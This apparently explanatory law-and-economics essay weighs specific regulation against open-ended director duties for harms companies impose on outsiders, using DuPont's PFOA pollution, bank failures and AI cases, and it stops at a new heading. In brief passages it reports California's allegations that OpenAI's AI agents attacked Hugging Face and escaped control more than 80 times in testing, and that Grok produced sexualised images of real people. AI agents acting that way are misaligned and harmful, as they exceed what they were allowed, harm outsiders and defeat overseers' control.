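# Specific Regulation versus Open-Ended Director Duties for Harms Companies Impose on Outsiders

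## The problem of harm to outsiders and the two legal answers

Companies sometimes profit from activities that injure people who never dealt with them. Lawmakers have two ways to address this. One is specific regulation, a statute or rule that forbids or requires a particular act and penalizes violations. The other is a company law duty that requires directors to consider outsiders' interests when making decisions. Such a duty can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, but it is open-ended, meaning that its content stays unsettled until a court applies it.

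An external harm is a cost that a company's activity imposes on people who have no contract with it. Economists call it a negative externality.

### A plant, a bank and an AI model

From 1951 the American chemical company DuPont used the compound PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and released it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents revealed by later lawsuits to reconstruct what followed. Executives met that May and considered three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn off the emissions, or keep using it and do nothing. They chose the last, and the company later more than doubled production.

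An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales put at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. They estimate the harm at $369 million, a deliberately low figure that counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage. DuPont was much more careful with its own workers. After two of seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA were born with eye and nostril defects, it moved female employees out of the unit, but it did not tell the neighbours or the public authorities.

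When a bank fails, other banks that lent to it or hold the same kinds of assets may fail too, leaving firms that never had an account there unable to borrow. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, calculate that US authorities committed $11.7 trillion in loans, guarantees and investments to contain such damage in 2008 and 2009.

The AI case is newer, and much of it is still alleged. Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, had a "spicy mode" that let users turn a photograph of a real person, who need not have used Grok, into a sexual image or video. According to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), the two US states sued over it on 23 November 2026, and more than a dozen individuals have also sued. Virginia's complaint relies on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated and posted about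 three million sexualised images in eleven days, more than 20,000 of which appeared to depict children.

### Why customers, investors and contracts do little

Customers can punish a company that treats them badly, but in these cases the customers got what they paid for. The people who bought Teflon pans were not the ones drinking the water in West Virginia. The Grok case may be worse, because some customers wanted the harmful images. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reports that the developer restricted image tools to subscribers in January 2026, and that Virginia alleges subscribers could still produce such images. The company says it tightened its protections promptly once it learned of the misuse.

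The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people who stand to be harmed can in principle negotiate a contract with whoever would harm them, so that the price reflects the harm. But the two parties must be able to find each other and know what is at stake. DuPont's neighbours did not know that PFOA existed. A firm that will want a loan in three years cannot negotiate today with every bank whose collapse might prevent it. Even people who do have contracts with a bank have little reason to charge it for taking risks, since they expect the government to rescue it. Armour and Gordon, in *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, cite an estimate that large US banks borrowed 0.29 percentage points more cheaply than small ones before the 2008 bailouts and 0.78 points more cheaply afterwards.

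That leaves investors, who bear the cost of an external harm only if the company has to pay for it, which may happen late or never. DuPont eventually paid a lot, including about $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 personal injury suits. Shapira and Zingales estimate that everything it paid was worth roughly $100 million when discounted to 1984. A profit-maximising manager cares about the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that somebody imposes it. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty is profitable only if that probability is above 19%. Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put it lower, since DuPont's exposure depended on several unlikely events. One was that a lawyer who had made a career of defending chemical companies took the other side.

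This calculation is made with hindsight, using the penalties DuPont paid as a stand-in for those its managers expected. Shapira and Zingales accept that they cannot confirm what odds anyone had in mind in 1984, and the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to hurt people. Still, the calculation is enough to show that a company could do this and leave its shareholders better off. Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector* makes a similar point about banks, whose ventures can have a positive expected value for investors and a negative one for the public.

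Experts disagree about how often maximising profit leads companies to harm outsiders. Many scholars and practitioners hold that companies which behave well also do better financially, and that polluters are eventually penalised. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% rejected the claim that profit maximisation creates significant external harms and only 30% accepted it. Shapira and Zingales chose to study DuPont because its reputation and resources made it an unlikely offender, so the case is good evidence that the usual restraints can fail together, but not of how often they do.

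### Directors, and who can sue them

Directors sit on a company's board. They appoint and supervise the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day, and they take some of the largest decisions themselves. They owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, and through the company they usually owe it to the shareholders. (British law reserves the word "fiduciary" for the loyalty side.)

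Section 170 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006* (2006) provides that a director owes the general duties "to the company". According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, this means that only the company can enforce them. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members, so the law allows shareholders to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Any damages go to the company.

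Even then, the business judgment rule gives directors a good deal of protection, because courts do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. In 1996 William Allen, then the head of Delaware's business court, gave the classic reason for this protection, which is that a director who was liable for the whole of a loss but received only a sliver of any gain would refuse risky projects that shareholders want. That is persuasive for shareholders because they can spread their money over many companies and absorb one failure, but a family with one well cannot spread its risk in the same way.

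An injured outsider normally lacks standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to sue directors for breach of duty, because they did not owe the duty to her. She can sue the company for the injury, as DuPont's neighbours did. Shareholders can bring the claim against directors through a derivative suit, but if the pollution was profitable, they have lost nothing and have little reason to do so.

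Petrin (2010), in *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management*, sorts the duties by whether the person would owe them without the company. A director driving a car owes other road users the same care as any other driver, and is personally liable for running one over. Nobody owes strangers a general duty to manage well, so a director owes that duty to the company, not to outsiders. In *Donnelly v. Handy* (1982), a Louisiana court applied much the same reasoning to homeowners who blamed a building firm's officer for poor supervision of the work on their house. The officer owed supervision to the firm, and the firm owed it to the homeowners, so their claim against him personally failed. The claim could have proceeded if they had alleged that he damaged the house himself.

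Some courts have departed from this position. A New York court accepted that officers who cut security at a shopping mall to raise profits could be personally liable to a customer wounded in a shooting there. California's highest court let a resident sue the board members of her condominium association over missing lights after an intruder attacked her. Petrin thinks such rulings are mistaken. They mostly involve closely held companies, and the usual position is still that an outsider sues the company.

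### Statutes with penalties

A statute backed by sanctions avoids the question of who directors owe duties to, because it needs only a named act, an enforcer and a penalty. US chemicals law, for instance, depends on companies reporting what they learn about the risks of their own products. In 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle an Environmental Protection Agency action over its failure to disclose information about PFOA. The agency could act without a shareholder complaining or a neighbour proving an illness.

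The same episode shows how such statutes can fail. DuPont's managers had estimated in 1984 that giving up PFOA would put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk, so the penalty was small compared with the gain. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, also largely spared chemicals already in use, including PFOA. Banks found gaps in their capital rules too. The rules sorted assets into risk classes, and Armour and Gordon describe how banks bought large amounts of the riskiest assets within each class.

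### Two choices inside one question

Specific regulation and open-ended director duties differ in two separate ways. Anyone who compares them on a single scale will attribute the effects of one difference to the other.

The first difference is precision. A rule sets out what it requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves a judge or regulator to decide afterwards. The second is whether the norm binds the company from outside or works from inside by binding the people who run it. Both rules and standards can be used in either way.

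An emission limit binds a company from outside, and that matters as much as how strict the limit is. DuPont had its own guideline of 1 part per billion for exposure in the community. When it measured more than that near the plant, it carried on and began revising the guideline.

Negligence law, which requires reasonable care, and bans on unfair business practices also bind companies from outside, but as standards rather than specific rules. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for unfair competition and public nuisance after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a software platform. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the statute as barring "unfair and unlawful business practices", a phrase that does not mention AI agents. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory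 has identified. Months after the attack, a court will have to decide what fairness required.

Precise norms can also bind individuals inside the company. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, courts hold executives personally liable for certain statutory violations because they had the authority to prevent them, even if they took no part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court read the federal food and drug act as giving such executives a "positive duty to seek out and remedy violations". The doctrine is an imperfect example of a precise norm because a court still decides who counts as responsible, but the statute specifies the violation.

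The open-ended duty on directors is in section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which requires them to promote the company's success for its members, meaning its shareholders, while "having regard" to, among other things, the impact on "the community and the environment". The law firm Pinsent Masons (2010) quotes a 2007 ministerial statement that "have regard" means "think about". According to the Act's official notes, lip service is not enough, but directors decide in good faith what counts as success, and they are not liable for a failure of process that would not have changed the decision.

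Four questions bring out how these tools differ in practice: whom the tool protects, how precise it is, who enforces it and who pays.

| Tool | Whom it protects | How precise | Who enforces | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | People exposed to the emission | A number | A regulator | The company |
| Negligence; ban on unfair practices | Injured people; the public | A court decides afterwards | Victims, state attorneys general, sometimes private groups | The company |
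| Responsible officer under food and drug law | Consumers | Violation named, responsible person left to the court | Public prosecutors | The officer |
| Duty to have regard to the community | The company, with the community as one factor | A court decides afterwards, deferring to good faith | The company, or shareholders suing for it | The director, to the company |

Negligence law protects injured people, but generally not those who lose only money. If oil from a spill gets into a beachfront hotel's swimming pool, the hotel can recover lost profits, but a hotel a few streets back that is empty because tourists stayed away usually cannot. Most victims of a bank failure are in the same position as the second hotel. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, faces a different obstacle in her privacy and data protection claim over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. According to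 Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*, Grok's developer argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach her privacy and that it did not determine what users typed.

Enforcers can act only on what they know. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than the company had made public, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Private groups can sometimes sue where a public enforcer has not. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four groups brought against five AI developers days before California sued under the same state law, seeks a court order but not money.

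Who pays is often the hardest of the four to determine. DuPont's big settlement came 33 years after the meeting, and by then the people who had decided in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped any mention in the press. Shareholders in 2017 bore the cost. A bank that has failed cannot pay for the harm it caused, which makes it "judgment-proof", and if the government steps in to prevent the failure, taxpayers carry the risk.

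## Economic models of rules, standards and penalties

Suppose a firm can spend $20 million on a safety precaution that cuts the chance of its activity doing $2 billion of harm to outsiders from 3% to 1%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $40 million, twice what it costs. The firm has assets of $500 million, so it could pay for only a quarter of the harm. These made-up figures are useful for testing economists' arguments about how the law can get a firm to spend the money.

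### When a rule is worth writing

A legislator who wants to require this specific precaution has to learn those figures before anyone acts. One who requires only "reasonable care" leaves that work to the firm, and to a court if something goes wrong. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the two approaches by their costs and when those costs arise. Rules typically cost more to create. Standards tend to cost more later, because each firm has to work out what a court would want and the court then has to work it out again.

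The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often firms and courts have to apply it. Suppose a regulator spends $6 million on finding the right precaution and writing it into a rule, while a statute requiring reasonable care costs $1 million to pass. Each time a firm or a court has to decide what the law requires, it spends $50,000 under the rule and $300,000 under the standard. The rule recovers its extra $5 million after 20 uses. A rule for something that thousands of factories do every day would reach 20 uses almost at once, but a rule for something that three firms do once a decade may never do so. Variety among plants also favors the standard. If plants come in ten designs that need ten different precautions, the regulator has to pay for ten studies, while a single statute requiring reasonable care covers every plant. The ten rules cost an extra $59 million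 and need a total of 236 uses to recover it.

Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule means for them, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is determined only after the event.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set. An emission limit can be one number for every plant, or it can vary with the size of the river and the distance to the nearest well, and in both cases the firm knows the limit in advance. Critics often complain that rules forbid harmless acts and miss harmful ones, but some of these complaints support more detailed rules rather than standards.

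A duty on directors to have regard to the community is about as easy to write as a law can be, but every board that tries to follow it must then put effort into working out what it means. Courts can reduce that effort, since each reasoned judgment gives later boards a little more guidance. But the business judgment rule slows this process, because a court that defers to the board seldom has to say what the right decision was.

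Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has few developers and fast-changing risks, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours standards. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that policymakers mostly begin with high-level principles and become more specific over time. Many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Their recommendation depends on regulators and outside parties closely monitoring developers' compliance, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. A vague duty that only shareholders can enforce lacks that supervision. They also assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that readers who reject their assumptions may prefer more rules.

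### Liability compared with safety regulation

If lawmakers want the firm to take this precaution, they can make it pay victims after a disaster or require the precaution beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better.

- **Who knows the risk.** The firm usually knows its own plant better than a regulator does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm.
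- **Who can pay.** A firm that cannot pay for the harm does not fear the whole of it, which favours regulation.
- **Who escapes suit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly or is hard to trace, as PFOA was for decades. This favours regulation too.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to inspect firms that will never have an accident. This often favours liability.

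Shavell thought that the law already broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and heavily regulating serious hazards to health or the environment.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), his formal version, concentrates on the first three. Firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across firms, so it has to set one required level of care for all of them. Its best choice is the level that would suit a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

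Adding a smaller neighbour to the worked example shows the trade-off. The neighbour has the same assets and can take the same $20 million precaution, but a disaster there would do only $500 million of harm. The precaution is worth only $10 million there, so the neighbour should skip it. Under liability alone neither firm takes it, although the larger firm should. If the regulator requires it of both, society gains a net $20 million at the larger firm's plant and loses $10 million at the neighbour's, for an overall gain of $10 million. With three such neighbours, the requirement would lose $30 million to gain $20 million, and liability alone would be better.

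Shavell finds that either regulation or liability can be the better tool. Regulation does better when firms resemble one another, or when their assets and the chance of suit are low. Often it is best to use both, and the regulator should then usually require less than it would if regulation stood alone, because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed the minimum. But if firms have too little to lose, adding liability changes nothing, and the regulator should set the requirement as though liability did not exist.

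In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. A firm that underestimates its risk will take too little care even if it can pay in full for the harm it causes, and a requirement can correct this.

### How large a penalty has to be

A profit-maximising firm takes a precaution when it costs less than the penalties and liability the firm expects to avoid by taking it. In symbols, it takes a precaution of cost c when

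c < pF + d × s × min(h, A)

Here F is the fine for omitting the precaution and p is the chance that the regulator detects the omission and imposes the fine. The second half is liability, where d is the fall in the chance of a disaster, s is the chance that victims sue and win, and min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. It follows from Shavell's model, in which a firm chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus its expected payments.

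Assume that victims always sue and win. The firm then avoids 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, by spending $20 million, so it does not spend the money. A $1 million fine that the regulator imposes half the time adds $500,000 to the firm's side of the calculation, which brings it to $10.5 million and changes nothing. For the fine to matter it has to supply the missing $10 million, and at a 50% chance of detection it must exceed $20 million. (The true threshold is about $20.2 million, since money spent on fines and precautions is no longer there for victims to take. The remaining figures ignore this.)

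A regulator who knows what the precaution costs needs a fine only just above $20 million. One who does not can instead set the fine so that the firm expects to pay for the harm it causes. If the firm pays F with probability p, it expects to pay pF, and setting that equal to the harm h gives a fine of h/p. A violation detected half the time therefore calls for a fine of twice the harm, and one detected a tenth of the time calls for ten times the harm. Leaving out the precaution does $40 million of expected harm, so with detection half the time, a fine on its own should be $80 million. If the firm already faces $10 million of expected liability, $60 million is enough. The firm would then take any equally effective precaution costing up to $40 million, which is what society would want.

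Applying the same multiplier to damages after a disaster does not work here. If victims won only half the time, h/p would be $4 billion, eight times what the firm owns, but the firm could still lose at most $500 million. A fine for skipping a precaution can be effective because it is small enough for the firm to pay and is charged whether or not the disaster happens.

### The judgment-proof firm

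Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. The firm with $500 million in assets likewise treats a $2 billion disaster as a $500 million one. Liability alone would lead it to take the precaution only if its assets exceeded $1 billion.

The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and the precaution saves it $10 million. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so taking the precaution cuts its expected liability from $15 million (3% of $500 million) to zero. That saving is still less than the precaution costs, but the firm would need only about $667 million in assets for liability to make the precaution worthwhile, provided that courts can recognise the right level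 of care.

Insurance could cover losses beyond the firm's assets, but the firm has little reason to buy it. Three-quarters of a full premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, and Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk would buy no cover. If the law requires full cover, a fairly priced premium is $60 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, so the firm saves $40 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the precaution. This depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the firm is. An insurer can verify a safety device, but may be unable to judge how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm takes care, the firm has less reason to be careful than it had when its own assets were at stake.

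Compulsory insurance also addresses whether the firm should be in the business at all, which safety rules do not. Suppose the activity earns $30 million before any of these costs. Even with the precaution, the total cost is $40 million, made up of $20 million for the precaution and $20 million of remaining expected harm (1% of $2 billion), so the firm should stop. But under a rule that merely requires the precaution, the firm pays $20 million for safety, expects to pay $5 million in liability, and continues with an expected profit of $5 million. With compulsory cover, it would face the full $40 million and close.

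Shavell considers other remedies, all imperfect. A minimum-assets requirement shuts out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. The threat of prison can deter people who have no more money to lose, though imprisonment is expensive. The law can also extend liability to parties that have assets and can control what the firm does, such as a parent company.

### Putting directors' money at risk

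Directors control what the firm does, but few have enough wealth to pay for a large disaster. Their incentives come from what they gain or lose as shareholders and what they might have to pay personally.

Suppose the directors together own 1% of the shares. The precaution costs the firm $20 million and saves it $10 million, so their share of the net cost is $100,000. Suppose also that a duty exposes them to a 0.5% chance of a $10 million personal judgment if they skip the precaution and none if they take it. The expected sanction is only $50,000, so they skip it and save $50,000. Since an unprotected firm has a 3% chance of disaster, the directors pay in about one disaster in six. They would take the precaution only if they paid in more than one in three.

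Changing one figure at a time shows when each tool works:

| Change to the example | Firm avoids | Directors' share of net cost | Personal sanction avoided | Precaution taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $1m fine, detected half the time | $10.5m | $95,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $12m fine, detected half the time | $16m | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| $21m fine, detected half the time, no personal liability | $20.5m | None | None | Yes |
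| Firm has $1.1bn, no personal liability | $22m | None | None | Yes |
| Chance of personal judgment rises to 1.2% | $10m | $100,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Directors own 5% of the shares | $10m | $500,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Insurance pays the personal judgment | $10m | $100,000 | None | No |

The third row is the most interesting for lawmakers, because neither the $12 million fine nor the personal liability would be enough alone. Companies give directors shares so that they will care about shareholders, but the row on share ownership shows that this makes directors less willing to protect outsiders when outsiders bear most of the harm.

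### The case for partial liability

The charters of large US corporations routinely excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions. The usual explanation is that fear of mistaken court rulings would make boards timid. Spamann (2015) argued in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?* that this explanation fails and that only the cost of litigation can justify excluding liability altogether.

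In his model, a manager or director chooses an action that is hidden from shareholders, who see only noisy signals of it. One signal is the share price, which moves for many reasons unrelated to the board. Another is a court's verdict, which the court reaches after reading internal documents and hearing witnesses. Under the informativeness principle, a standard result in contract theory, the best incentive scheme uses every free signal that carries information and gives less weight to the noisier ones. If the errors in the two signals are unrelated, each signal's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, the usual measure of how widely it scatters.

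If verdicts have four times the variance of the share price, the verdict should get a quarter of the price's weight. With every other quantity in the model set to 1, the best scheme gives the share price a weight of 0.50 when it is the only signal. When both signals are used, the price gets 0.44 and the verdict 0.11. The total incentive rises from 0.50 to about 0.56 while the manager bears slightly less risk, because errors in one signal partly cancel errors in the other. Noise in verdicts is therefore a reason to make liability small, not to abolish it. Spamann suggests, for illustration, that a chief executive might owe 1% of a loss and each director a tenth of that. If the firm in the example lost everything, the chief executive would owe $5 million and each director $500,000.

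He still concludes that liability for ordinary business decisions in listed companies is probably not worth having. The trial over the Disney company's payments to its former president lasted 37 days. Lawyers in such a case can cost more than $10 million, and senior managers' time may cost more. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most lucrative cases, which may not be the ones where deterrence matters most. Share prices already give a fairly good signal. Business decisions also vary so much that courts have little to compare a board with, whereas they can compare one surgeon with another.

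External harm weakens the part of this argument that relies on share prices. A company's share price does not reflect costs the company never pays, and Spamann calls this "no governance", an extreme case of worse governance. Litigation costs also look different, because a disaster has only a 1% chance once the firm takes the precaution. Even if every disaster led to a $10 million trial, the expected cost would be $100,000, against a net social gain of $20 million.

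Spamann thinks the right amount of liability may be zero where courts can barely tell good decisions from bad ones, as may be the case when they judge whether a bank's managers took excessive risks. Changing how executives are paid might do more. Setting liability at 1% of the company's loss also raises a problem after a profitable harm such as DuPont's, because the company may have no loss. To protect outsiders, courts would have to measure the harm to them.

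### Over-caution and hindsight

Campbell (2010), in *Normative Justifications for Lax (or No) Corporate Fiduciary Duties*, criticized the argument for lenient duties. Supporters of that argument say that directors who could be held liable would refuse worthwhile risks (William Allen's point), that judges who know how a decision turned out will find more negligence than there was, and that good people may refuse to serve. Campbell replied that the argument depends on unproven factual assumptions, and wanted managers to be liable for the full economic loss they cause, as economists generally recommend for other people.

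Full liability goes too far on the example's figures. Directors who own 1% of the shares will support a precaution if their share of its net cost is less than the expected sanction it saves them. Suppose every disaster at a careless firm led to a $10 million personal judgment. The expected sanction would be $300,000, and directors would support a precaution costing up to $40 million, which equals its benefit to society. If the judgment were $20 million, they would spend up to $70 million of the company's money to prevent $40 million of harm. With losses in the billions, a single judicial error could also ruin a director who had done nothing wrong. Spamann's partial liability avoids most of these problems, though someone has to set the percentage roughly right.

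If hindsight led a court to make directors pay $10 million after every disaster, whether or not they had taken the precaution, directors would still take it. The precaution would cut their expected sanction from $300,000 to $100,000, and the $200,000 they save is more than their $100,000 share of the net cost. But careful directors would still expect to lose $100,000, so they may ask for more pay, leave the board, or move the company out of the activity.

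When Spamann wrote, it was unclear how strong the bias was in practice. He found mixed results in experiments on judges and no evidence from corporate cases. The decision that critics cite most, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, faulted directors for accepting a takeover offer without informing themselves properly, which if anything was taking too little risk. He conceded that random errors discourage risk, because a mistaken verdict can make a director pay damages but never earns her a reward, and a riskier strategy increases the possible damages. He proposed adjusting the scheme, for example by telling courts to penalise only excessive caution. That might suit shareholders, but it would be the wrong adjustment for outsiders whom corporate risk-taking can harm, such as people living next to a chemical plant.

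Driving companies out of an activity matters most when the activity does outsiders more good than the company can charge for. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that society may then do better to collect some information about risk in advance and base safety standards on it. A company that complied would be free of liability in some situations and face reduced penalties in others. This lowers the risk of litigation without leaving safety to the company. It also makes the regulator's mistakes more serious, because victims of a badly written requirement may have nobody to sue. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that regulators make errors, as courts do.

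### What a model can settle

Economic models can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Spamann's model shows that judicial error does not by itself imply that directors should never pay damages. Shavell's model shows that first principles alone cannot establish that either liability or regulation is better in every case.

The size of these effects is a separate question. Spamann says that whether litigation costs more than it is worth is ultimately an empirical question. Shavell bases his view that the law already makes broadly sensible choices on a comparison of each activity's typical features with his four factors. He did not measure what would have happened under a different choice.

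Some of the assumptions also favour one side. In Shavell's model, the regulator lacks information but otherwise tries to minimise the total cost to society. The model leaves out lobbying, so it will overstate the case for regulation. DuPont, for example, helped to shape the statute meant to govern its own chemicals. Spamann assumes that duties affect directors only through money, and accepts that his analysis does not apply to outside directors if they serve for altruistic reasons. Many people who favour open-ended duties expect them to work by changing what directors think their job is, and a model that leaves out this effect is not evidence against it.

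The inputs can also be hard to estimate. If the precaution cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 2.5% instead of 1%, it would be worth $10 million and the firm would be right to refuse it. A chemical company may have records from similar plants that help it tell these cases apart. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood, and a regulator setting a fine there would have to guess at the harm, the chance of detection and the effect of the precaution.

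## The corporate-law dispute over directors as protectors of the public

Spamann's model leaves out what directors think their job is, which corporate lawyers have argued about since the early 1930s. Two American law professors, Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd, began the argument, and both regarded directors as trustees. According to Hill (2020), in *Corporations, Directors’ Duties and the Public/Private Divide*, Berle held that they were trustees for the shareholders, while Dodd saw the corporation as a public institution whose directors also owed duties to employees, creditors and consumers. Berle's position came largely from distrust of managers. He thought directors would have nearly absolute economic power if the law stopped holding them to account, and that this might be unsafe even if they meant well.

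The employees, creditors and consumers Dodd discussed deal with the company. Pargendler (2026) observes in *Deprogramming Corporations* that only the more recent debate has focused on interests as broad as climate change and human rights, where most of the people affected have no contract with the company.

### Directors for shareholders, statutes for everyone else

The best-known defence of Berle's side is the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 article in the *New York Times*. Friedman argued that a company's executives work for its owners, and that their job is to make as much money as they can while obeying the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires is spending other people's money, through lower dividends, lower wages or higher prices. He compared this to a tax that nobody voted for, and argued that shareholders who want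 cleaner air can spend their own dividends on it.

The case for running companies in shareholders' interests does not depend on the claim that shareholders own them. Lawyers object to that claim because shareholders do not own a company as a person owns ordinary property, and executives work for the company. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman declared in *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001) that no serious competitor remained to the view that corporate law should mainly pursue long-term shareholder value. Workers, lenders and suppliers receive what their contracts promise and shareholders get whatever is left, so shareholders usually gain when the business as a whole produces more, provided that it pays for the damage it does. Making it pay is the job of environmental law, labour law, tax and tort (the law of civil injuries). Pargendler calls this approach "modularity" because each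 field of law deals with one problem.

If a regulator makes a firm expect to pay for the harm it does, directors who care only about profit will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. They do not need to care about the firm's neighbours, and no court has to decide whether they weighed the neighbours' interests properly.

Leo Strine, who headed Delaware's business court and later its supreme court, reached a similar conclusion by looking at who has power over directors. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he pointed out that only shareholders elect directors under Delaware law, and only they can sue to enforce directors' duties. He thought telling the public to rely on directors' goodwill distracts it from demanding laws that would protect it.

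All of this assumes that government regulates adequately. According to Aneil Kovvali, a law professor whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kovvali on Government Failure and Corporate Reform* (2026), most commentators in the dispute agree that ideally government would penalise harmful conduct and companies would pursue profit. On this view, directors should balance other interests only when government fails to act. Much therefore depends on how often government fails and what directors would do about it.

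### When government does not do its share

Companies help write the laws that should restrain them, as DuPont did with the chemicals statute of 1976. If directors must maximise profit, and lobbying against a pollution limit costs less than complying with it, their duty to shareholders gives them a reason to lobby. Strine himself argued, in a 2015 article with Nicholas Walter, that companies' political influence over regulation undermines the case for a corporate law concerned only with shareholders.

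Some supporters of the division of labour wanted government to do little. Pargendler recalls Friedman's worry that talk of social responsibility would strengthen the view that outside forces must control the pursuit of profit. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose theory treats a company as a web of private contracts, listed clean-air and workplace-safety rules in 1978 among the measures that threatened to destroy the large corporation. These political views do not refute the economic argument, but a country that combined boards concerned only with profit and regulators with little power would leave people such as DuPont's neighbours with nobody to protect them.

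Even a well-meaning government would miss some harms. Bruner, in *Corporate Governance Reform and the Sustainability Imperative*, draws on the legal scholar Sarah Light, who notes that managers make decisions with serious environmental consequences long before their companies release any pollution. She adds that environmental law works badly against harms that build up from many small sources, such as climate change. Nobody can write a regulation that covers every contingency, so people inside the company always have choices to make. Pargendler stresses that corporate law determines who makes them. Kovvali gives speech and personal dignity as areas where government often cannot interfere or cannot provide an adequate remedy.

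Kovvali also gives an argument for the other side. A legislature may decline to act because voters disagree, and it is far from obvious that this is a failure. A board that adopts the rejected policy anyway is doing roughly what Friedman objected to.

### Harm that nobody can clean up afterwards

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that Friedman's advice to donate the dividends works only if someone can later undo the harm for about what the company would have spent to avoid it. For example, shareholders who object to a retailer's sales of high-capacity gun magazines could spend their extra dividends on reducing gun violence, but it would be cheaper for the retailer to stop selling the magazines.

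DuPont is an even clearer example. No charity could have removed PFOA from the neighbours' blood for what an incinerator would have cost, so a shareholder who cared about the neighbours needed the company to act. Friedman's advice holds up better for a company that wants to support an opera house, because shareholders can donate just as effectively themselves.

Hart and Zingales also proposed a theory of why companies stop acting ethically, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it runs cleanly and $110 million if it pollutes, and the pollution does $30 million of harm. A shareholder with 1% of the shares counts each dollar of the victims' losses as one cent of her own. In a vote on whether to pollute, she compares a $100,000 gain on her shares with harm that she counts as a $300,000 loss, so she votes no.

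A bidder who plans to pollute offers $105 million for the company, and can later force anyone who holds out to sell at the old price. A shareholder who opposes the pollution expects the bid to succeed whatever she does, and accepting is worth $50,000 to her. If her refusal would decide the outcome one time in a hundred, her moral objection counts for only $3,000 against that gain, so she sells. When the other shareholders reason the same way, the company ends up polluting, even though all of them would have voted against it. AI companies that began with a public mission and then needed investors face the same pressure.

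Their remedy was to let shareholders vote on such policies and have directors follow the vote. This changes what directors owe shareholders but creates no duty to outsiders, who get only as much protection as shareholders choose to give them. If the shareholder in the example counted a dollar of harm as a quarter of a cent, she would vote to pollute.

Shareholders' moral concerns also may not reach the boardroom. EIN Presswire's *Socially Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, an unsigned summary of a theoretical paper, concludes that under present US law neither director elections nor managers' incentives transmit them. Most shareholders have too little at stake to inform themselves, and campaigning to elect sympathetic directors is expensive. A federal rule does let shareholders put proposals to a company's annual vote, but Andrew Behar, whose organisation As You Sow campaigns through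 such proposals, warned in December 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission might soon scrap it (Behar 2026, *As You Sow CEO*).

### Changing the corporation itself

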